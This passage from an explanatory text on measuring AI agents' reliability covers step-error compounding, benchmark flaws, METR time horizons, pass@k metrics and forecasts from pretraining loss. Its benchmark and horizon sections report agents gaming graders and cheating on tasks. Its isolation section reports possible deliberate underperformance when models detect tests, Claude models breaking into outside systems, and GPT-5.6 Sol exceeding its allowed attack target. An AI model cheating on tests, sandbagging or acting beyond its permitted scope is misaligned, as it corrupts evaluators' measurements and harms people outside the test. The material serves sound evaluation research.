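Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent's errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. To succeed 80% of the time, the agent needs a step accuracy p for which p⁵⁰ = 0.8, so

p = 0.8^(1/50) ≈ 0.9955

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent needs 99.55% accuracy per step to complete 80% of 50-step tasks, or one error in about 225 steps. An accuracy of 99% would look excellent on most component tests, but an agent with that accuracy at each step would complete only 61% of the tasks.

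Confirming such a high accuracy takes many items. As with the bank's wrong payments, 95% confidence requires n items without a mistake, where pⁿ = 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99555 ≈ 670

If the model makes one mistake, the test needs about 1,060 items. A model with an accuracy of exactly 99.55% has only a 5% chance of answering 670 items without a mistake, and it would need an accuracy of about 99.9% to have an even chance. A single error in the answer key would also make a perfect model fail, so the bank would have to check its key very carefully.

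Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task can be before the success rate drops to s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, while a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance on a 693-step task. Their accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, so a component test with 100 items would often fail to separate them, even though one can handle tasks ten times as long.

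### Why the steps aren't independent

These calculations are only a baseline because they assume that errors are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, calls this assumption a useful null model that experiments haven't confirmed as a law. Long tasks can be easier than the formula predicts because agents recover from some errors, or harder because errors lead to more errors.

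Recovery is common among successful runs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successes on 36 tasks and found that in 39% to 44% of them, depending on how the agent had been trained, an error had appeared and the agent had repaired it. The formula would have counted all of these as failures. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, the accuracy it needs on the 50-step task becomes

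p = 1 − 0.00445 / (1 − r)

If 30% of errors are repaired, the required accuracy is 99.4%, barely lower than with no repair. If 90% are repaired, it falls to 95.5%, which a component test could confirm with about 65 items.

Actual recovery rates seem closer to the lower figure. Across 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had computer-use agents resume their own failed runs from the middle, without hints. The frontier models recovered in only about 22% to 24% of cases, although GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started from the beginning. The sample is hard because it contains only runs that the agents had already failed.

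Whether an agent recovers from an error depends largely on whether the environment reveals it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected building site, but they often left out necessary steps when nothing prompted them. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents seldom noticed their own mistakes but often recovered because the environment gave them rich feedback, whereas computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck. The bank's agent is poorly placed to recover from refunding the wrong fee, because the tool will usually report success.

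Errors also cluster. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Task difficulty may explain part of this, since a hard task will produce several errors in a row even if none causes the next.

Sinha and colleagues tested for a causal effect by planting errors. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and the necessary knowledge, so the task tested only execution. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

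When the models answered without reasoning first, most were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models did worse as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

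Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single reply. These are the largest numbers of additions that models from 2025 could do with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step under the independence formula. Confirming that accuracy with single-step items would require about 29,000 correct answers in a row, so one long chain tests very reliable models much more efficiently than thousands of separate items. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks, in which an agent has many possible actions and several plans may be correct.

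The experiment exposes a weakness in tests like T-Eval, which always show the model a correct history. If the model becomes less accurate after its own mistakes, its score is likely to be too high. The bank can test for this by giving the agent a transcript in which it has already refunded the wrong fee and a later message reveals the mistake, then checking whether the agent corrects it.

Failures of this kind appear to be common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The bank should include mistakes planted both early and late in the transcript, because an agent has fewer ways to recover as a task goes on (*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, 2026).

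## Running whole tasks with tools

In a whole-task test, unlike a component test, the agent has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. A whole-task score is better evidence of how well the agent would do the job, but it depends on much more than the model. Auditors have also found serious faults in most of the best-known tests.

### Setting up a run

A run begins with a task and a starting state. For the bank's lost-card request, the starting state is a database in which the customer has two active cards and three withdrawal fees. Every run needs a fresh copy of this database, because if an earlier run has already refunded the fees, the task is different.

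The environment is everything the agent can act on, such as files, websites, databases and a simulated customer, and it has to include whatever the task requires. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) studied published "skills", folders of instructions that give an agent a workflow. About 70% of the skills they collected needed command-line tools, and 66% needed a password or access key. Even a capable agent may fail without the key, so the researchers counted a run only if the agent passed, failed or ran out of time without an infrastructure error.

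The evaluator also chooses the harness and sets limits on time and tokens. These limits can change a comparison between models. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would probably have widened the gap, because it would have cut off many more of Sol's runs than Astra's.

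After the agent stops, the grader checks the final state, compares the agent's answer with a key, or has a language model apply a rubric. The evaluator then repeats the run, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

### One τ²-Bench task from first message to grade

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service at a shop, an airline and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. In the phone company's tasks, both the agent and the customer have tools, because the agent can't change the settings on the customer's phone.

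In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service". Before the conversation starts, a program puts his simulated phone in airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. The model playing Smith is given his name, his number and the complaint, but not the cause. It is instructed to follow the agent's guidance, show mild frustration if the first fix fails, and treat the problem as solved once the status bar shows a signal.

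In the published run, Smith describes the problem, and the agent asks for identification and looks up his account by phone number. It then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he can see any signal. Smith's tool reports both faults, but he mentions only what the agent asked about, airplane mode and the missing signal. He turns airplane mode off at the agent's request, but there is still no signal. The agent asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells him to take it out and put it back. The signal returns, and Smith ends the conversation.

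The grader now checks only that the phone's service status is "connected". It is, so the agent passes. The task file also lists the two actions that solve the problem, but the phone company's tasks are graded only on the final state. An agent would also pass if it first made Smith try several useless fixes, or if it never asked who he was. At a bank, skipping the identity check would be a serious failure, so the bank's grader should also check the order of events. In the airline and shop tasks, the agent must leave the database in the right state and give the customer all the essential information, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

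The simulated customer can also make mistakes. In this run, Smith never shows the frustration that his instructions call for, though this does no harm. Annotators found customer errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, and 13 of those had errors that made the task impossible. For the phone company, 8 of 50 conversations had customer errors, which made the task impossible in 3. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to the phone's tools, which leave the customer less room to improvise.

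If the customer ruins 13% of airline conversations, even a perfect agent scores about 87%. It would pass all four runs of the same task only about 57% of the time (0.87⁴), assuming the customer's errors are independent between runs. The bank should read a sample of failed conversations before blaming the agent, and either repeat or exclude those the customer ruined.

### What the main tests demand

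The main whole-task tests differ in what the agent does and what the grader checks. Most of the task counts below come from *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ten agent benchmarks.

| Test | What the agent does | How the grader decides | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes a reported bug in a Python project | Runs tests that the agent hasn't seen | 500 |
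| SWE-Bench Pro | Makes longer changes to a codebase | Runs tests that the agent hasn't seen | 731 public |
| Terminal-Bench | Completes jobs by typing commands | Runs tests on the result | 89 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using a browser and other tools | Compares a short answer with a key | 165 |
| OSWorld | Operates ordinary desktop programs | Runs a script that checks the outcome | 369 |
| τ²-Bench | Helps a simulated customer | Checks the final state and, in some tasks, what the agent told the customer | 279 |

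GAIA is the simplest to grade, but a correct short answer may come from research, memory or luck, and the grade doesn't show which. OSWorld and τ²-Bench grade the changes an agent makes to its environment, which are harder to get right by accident.

By late 2026, evaluators had stopped relying on several of these tests in their original form. OpenAI has withdrawn its support for both coding benchmarks in the table and now reports results on OSWorld 2.0. Sierra, which developed τ²-Bench, has released τ³-Bench with corrections to the existing tasks. The new version adds a banking domain in which the agent must search company documents, so the bank could reasonably start there.

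### Why OpenAI dropped two coding tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable programmer.

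In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One task is to make a code-diagramming tool read type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer fixed three at once, and the tests cover all three.

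The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, but some of the leading models' points came from tasks they shouldn't have been able to solve, so they had solved fewer of the other tasks than their scores suggest. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced a certain parameter. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the bug report didn't mention it.

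OpenAI then tested three models for contamination. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a snippet of its description. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, supplied details of both the description and the fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

OpenAI later retracted that recommendation. Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken, while engineers in a separate review, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch.

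If 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. One possible reason is that the tests for some tasks would pass an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. Some models may also have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the solutions.

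The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. To find those, an auditor has to examine attempts that passed.

### Tests that agents can pass without doing the task

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests directly for lenient graders. Three frontier models attempted 1,860 tasks from five collections of terminal tasks, including Terminal-Bench, with instructions to pass without solving the problem. They found shortcuts in 409 tasks (22%) without seeing the grader's code. A language model labeled which passes were shortcuts, and a manual check of the first 49 affected tasks found no false alarms.

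Wang and colleagues gave their auditing agent, BenchJack, the code of ten benchmarks. It found 219 flaws, and for nine of the benchmarks it built a method of scoring close to 100% without solving a single task. The affected benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. Two of the most damaging design faults were letting the agent being tested share an environment with the grader, and trusting test results that the agent could alter.

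Both studies tested deliberate cheating, so they show what is possible, not how often cheating happens in ordinary runs. A 22% rate of exploitable tasks doesn't mean that a fifth of any model's passes are false, but the trajectories behind a high score still need checking, particularly for a model with a record of taking shortcuts.

Some of these faults are easy to repair. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could no longer cheat on OSWorld or WebArena, a test of web browsing, although another attacker might still find a way. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit after a single round of repairs. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the basic design, which a patch can't change when the agent and the grader run in the same environment.

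Customer-service tests can contain errors in their tasks and answer keys. A Princeton leaderboard uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Its page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists the problems with the rest. These include wrong passenger details in the answer key, requests about dates that have already passed, and answers that require cancellations the airline's policy forbids, so that an agent that correctly refuses to cancel fails the task.

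Two quick checks catch many of these faults. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, except those where refusing is correct, and a known solution to each task should pass. Barres and colleagues automated both checks for their phone-company tasks. Their program combines small phone problems, such as airplane mode and a loose SIM card, into 2,285 possible tasks. It confirms that each task's listed solution works and that the task remains unsolved until the last step. The bank could build its refund tasks the same way, from a short list of fees, exceptions and missing documents.

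### Time horizons

Percentages on different benchmarks aren't comparable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by rating each task by how long it takes a person, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task.

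An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a falling curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, a formula that METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

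t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the term in brackets is 1/4. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours if β is 1, but only 45 minutes if β is 0.5. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in reliability.

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, though people often take it to mean that the agent works unattended for 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a 12-hour task in much less time.

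The method needs tasks that are hard for the agent, and METR has repeatedly run short of them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite took people 16 hours or more, and METR labelled estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The shortage was already making estimates imprecise in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

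In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated suite, which includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a suite whose longest tasks are eight times the current horizon would last less than 11 months. Timing three experts on a single 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, so METR will have trouble keeping up.

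METR's new suite also includes tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon of a working week on checkable software tasks therefore doesn't imply that a model will show good judgement over a week of work.

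Cheating can affect the estimate even more than a shortage of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it, so the result depends on how those runs are counted. According to Metavert, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives the most cautious estimate of what the model did without cheating, but it might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

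Outside analysts have tested the statistics behind METR's time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than its figure for any one model, and a company choosing between two models with horizons of 30 and 40 hours should treat them as equal.

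### Success once in k tries, or every time

An agent's success rate on a task can be summarised in two very different ways when it has several tries. If it succeeds with probability p and its tries are independent, then

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success in all k tries) = p^k

Evaluators use pass@k for the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k for the probability that it succeeds in all k. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task on each of four independent attempts, its pass@4 is about 99% and its pass^4 is about 24%. The same agent could therefore look almost perfect or unreliable, depending on which metric a developer reports.

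Pass@k is the right measure when something can recognise the successful try. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent four times and keep the version that works. Pass@k also suits claims about danger, since an attacker can keep trying. The bank can't issue four refunds and keep the correct one, so pass@4 isn't useful to it. Its claim that the agent resolves 90% of requests is about the average success rate over single tries, and pass^k shows whether the agent behaves erratically despite that average.

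An average score isn't enough to calculate pass@k or pass^k for a whole benchmark, because it doesn't show whether the agent fails the same tasks every time. If an agent that averages 70% does, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 70%. If it instead has an independent 70% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@4 is 99% and its pass^4 is 24%. Real agents fall between these two cases.

METR gives an example from GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If the mixed tasks are treated as coin flips, the two measures come out as follows:

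| | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| A third always passed, a third always failed, a third coin flips | 65% | 35% |
| Every task a coin flip | 94% | 6% |

Both agents have the same average, 50%. Evaluators therefore have to repeat each task and work out the measures task by task. With n runs of a task and c successes, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

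pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Five successes in six runs give 5/15, or 33%, for k = 4. Putting the observed rate of 5/6 into p⁴ would give 48%, which is too high on average because chance variation in a small sample inflates the fourth power.

Barres and colleagues ran each task four times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-run score was 49% on the phone-company tasks and about the same on the airline tasks, but its phone-company score fell faster as k rose, evidently because its failures there were spread over more tasks. Results varied between runs even though the models ran at temperature 0, the setting meant to make their output as predictable as possible, so using that setting doesn't remove the need for repeated runs.

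### Drawing out what the model can do

A low score may result from a weak harness or a small token budget. METR therefore first tries each new model on a small development set, where it chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The harness may be a simple loop or a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. METR then runs the model on a larger, separate test set, which keeps it from tuning the harness to the test tasks. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough tokens.

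Barres and colleagues show that the same model can score very differently when the set-up changes. They gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini control of the customer's phone and a written summary of the problem, so neither model had to talk to anyone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than in the ordinary test, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Much of the apparent weakness in troubleshooting was difficulty in guiding a customer. With John Smith's SIM card, for example, an agent that reads the phone's status itself sees both faults at once.

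That experiment changed the set-up but also made the task easier. In a second comparison, Barres and colleagues changed only the prompt, which is part of the harness. They rewrote the company's policy as a step-by-step workflow, and both models did slightly better. But when the agent also had the list of correct tool calls, the workflow lowered its score. They suspect that the extra instructions confused it. A harness that helps in one set-up can do harm in another, so evaluators have to test changes rather than assume they will help.

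Shaposhnikov and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. They ran 19 combinations of agent and model on about 1,000 tasks, with and without the relevant skill, for about 38,000 valid runs in total. Having the skill significantly changed how the agents worked. Some of that change comes from the scoring, though, because one of the two rubrics measures whether the agent followed the preferences stated in the skill. In a task about updating a script, for instance, the agent earns points for confirming its identity with one exact command, but an agent that has never seen the skill may do the job correctly in another way. Only the other rubric, which measures task completion, can show that testing with the bare harness missed an ability.

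The choice of harness depends on the claim. The bank can show that its agent is ready by testing it in the harness that customers will use, with the same limits. An evaluator who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous needs the strongest harness and the largest budget that a determined user could plausibly assemble.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI names this as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. For capability scores, the main worry is that a model might deliberately underperform.

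The opposite mistake, treating a real system as part of a test, can harm people outside the evaluation. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. METR investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

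After that incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a real improvement in how the model tends to behave, but evaluators shouldn't rely on it to keep a model contained, especially if the model might have recognised the test.

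The test environment itself has to isolate the agent, and the bank's evaluator should check that it does before the first run. The evaluator should use the agent's account and keys inside the environment to try to open an outside website, reach the real payment system and edit the grader's files. If any attempt works, the run should wait until someone closes the gap.

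## Forecasting agent performance from a base model

Whole-task tests require a finished agent, but developers must choose the training text and network design long before they have one. At that stage they have only a base model, which might write the customer's next message as well as its own in a customer-service test.

Developers could post-train every candidate base model and test the resulting agents, but this is expensive, as Olmo 3's nine days of post-training suggest. A bad choice of base model is also hard to reverse. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue in *APTBench* that changing a model's core abilities after pre-training is prohibitively expensive and often works poorly. Developers therefore look for a measurement of the base model that forecasts how well the agent will perform.

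Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pre-training as giving a model knowledge, post-training as letting the model access that knowledge, and the harness as letting the model apply it. A test of the base model covers only what pre-training provides, so any forecast of agent performance based on that test leaves out a lot.

### The case for loss

The simplest forecast uses pretraining loss, the base model's average error in predicting unseen text. Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, a base model with lower loss should make a better agent.

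In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology site Machine Heart (机器之心) lists Pachocki's practical reasons for using loss. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, when a forecast is most useful.

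OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. The corresponding perplexities are about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the November model. Cotra and Denain calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

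Pachocki also links points on this scale to abilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The link between 0.76 and mathematics was observed afterward. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can extrapolate the curve to 0.70 without knowing what a model at that point will be able to do.

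A controlled experiment gives better evidence that loss predicts ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, so a small model trained for a long time could match a larger one trained briefly. But the experiment used the same text collection, tokenizer and architecture throughout, and companies' models differ in all three.

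### Equal losses and unequal models

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But he objects to Pachocki's further proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His objection is about policy, but his figures are just as relevant to forecasting.

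He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these models but ranks third on the index, 12 points behind o3. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 15.5 points apart. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model, as the equal losses suggest, no test of that base model could have predicted the gap, because both models started from it.

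Loss does correctly rank GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the two models in the table that OpenAI didn't train to reason at length before answering. This is very little evidence, but it fits Kaplan's summary, which Faisal quotes, that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability and no upper bound. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable than its loss would suggest.

Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, and their index scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Over a wider range, a lower loss does go with a higher score:

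| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Forecasting the index from a model's loss requires knowing how much the index rises for a given fall in loss, and that ratio keeps changing. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, the index rose by about one point for every 0.001 that the loss fell. The November model's loss is 0.012 below Fable 5.2's, so applying that ratio gives a forecast of about 192. The actual score is more than five points lower, an error over twice the gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (177.4), which are both commercially available.

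The exchange rate is unstable partly because post-training was improving at the same time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, separates the two effects using 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. They range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fits a straight-line formula:

index = a − b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

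In the formula, loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in the index. The value of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. So if two base models have the same loss but one becomes a finished model a year later, the later one will score about seven points higher. That is about half the yearly improvement of the best open-weight reasoning models, which is 13.3 points. A forecast calibrated on last year's models would therefore be about seven points too low, though Ivanov doubts that the exact figure carries over to closed models.

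The 2026 acceleration also makes old calibrations unreliable. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's index scores sped up much less than its loss did.

### Why OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses aren't comparable

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about limits than about forecasting. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four weaknesses of loss that Pachocki names in his own post. Loss misses advances outside pre-training, which is Kaplan's main objection. It is also detached from evaluations that anyone can act on, it is hard to compare across laboratories, and nobody knows how low it can go. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside an index measured after post-training and more specific tests.

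Loss values cannot be compared across laboratories, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, less than half that of OpenAI's strongest model in November 2026, yet nobody thinks Claude 1 is the better model. As Faisal reports, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Converting the curves to percentages still doesn't make the two companies' progress comparable. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, and the minimum loss this creates is unknown and probably different for OpenAI's code and Anthropic's text. OpenAI's loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's 23% drop would be 59% of the possible improvement over GPT-3.5 if the minimum loss on its code were 0.6, but only 23% if that minimum were zero.

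Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared dataset for all the companies. That would remove the difference in texts, and reporting bits per byte would remove most of the difference in tokenizers. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI also changed tokenizers within its own curve, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary with longer tokens, which are each harder to predict, so an uncorrected curve would understate GPT-4o's improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small.

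Measuring on code could also mislead, because recent models train on more code and may have improved at it more than at other text. Ivanov checked this by measuring every base model on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the result. This suggests that using code in general is not a problem, but OpenAI's codebase could still be unusual in a way that affects the result.

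### Turning trajectories into questions

Ordinary benchmarks aren't clearly better than loss at predicting agent performance. Qin and colleagues compared base models' benchmark scores with the same models' scores after post-training on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their later SWE-bench Verified scores spanned about 30 points. Scores on EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems, and GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, also correlated only weakly with bug fixing.

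A developer couldn't have used MMLU to guess which of the six base models would make the best coding agent. But because the six MMLU scores hardly vary, the result doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant to agents. It also doesn't show that the base models differed by 30 points in potential, since an unknown part of that gap came from post-training.

Qin and colleagues built APTBench to measure a base model's potential as an agent more directly. They collect records of people or agents completing a task, keep only the successful ones, and turn them into questions that a base model can answer by continuing text. A typical question gives the task and the first T steps, and the model has to supply or recognise step T + 1. APTBench has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on deep research, which means searching the web to answer a question or write a report.

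| Ability | Software engineering | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose the next step in fixing a bug | Choose what to search for or read next |
| Action | Write the next terminal command | Write the final answer from the pages found |
| Skills specific to the job | Find the faulty lines or pick the patch that works | Pick the statements that a web page supports |

The format depends on how many good answers a question could have. A terminal command is short and fairly definite, so the model writes it out, and it has to match the original exactly. Several plans might be reasonable at the same point, so planning questions are multiple-choice. A language model usually makes the wrong options by spoiling the right one, for example by swapping two steps, leaving one out or adding a pointless one. For bug fixing, the wrong plans come from later in the same trajectory, and the wrong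 patches are other models' failed attempts. Most prompts begin with three worked examples.

This works even though the base model can't hold a conversation, but as in T-Eval, a fixed answer key can reject good answers. If the recorded command is "pip install numpy scipy", a model that writes "pip install scipy numpy" gets no credit, even though it installs the same two packages. The model may also recognise a spoiled plan by its clumsy wording, in which case the question tests reading more than planning.

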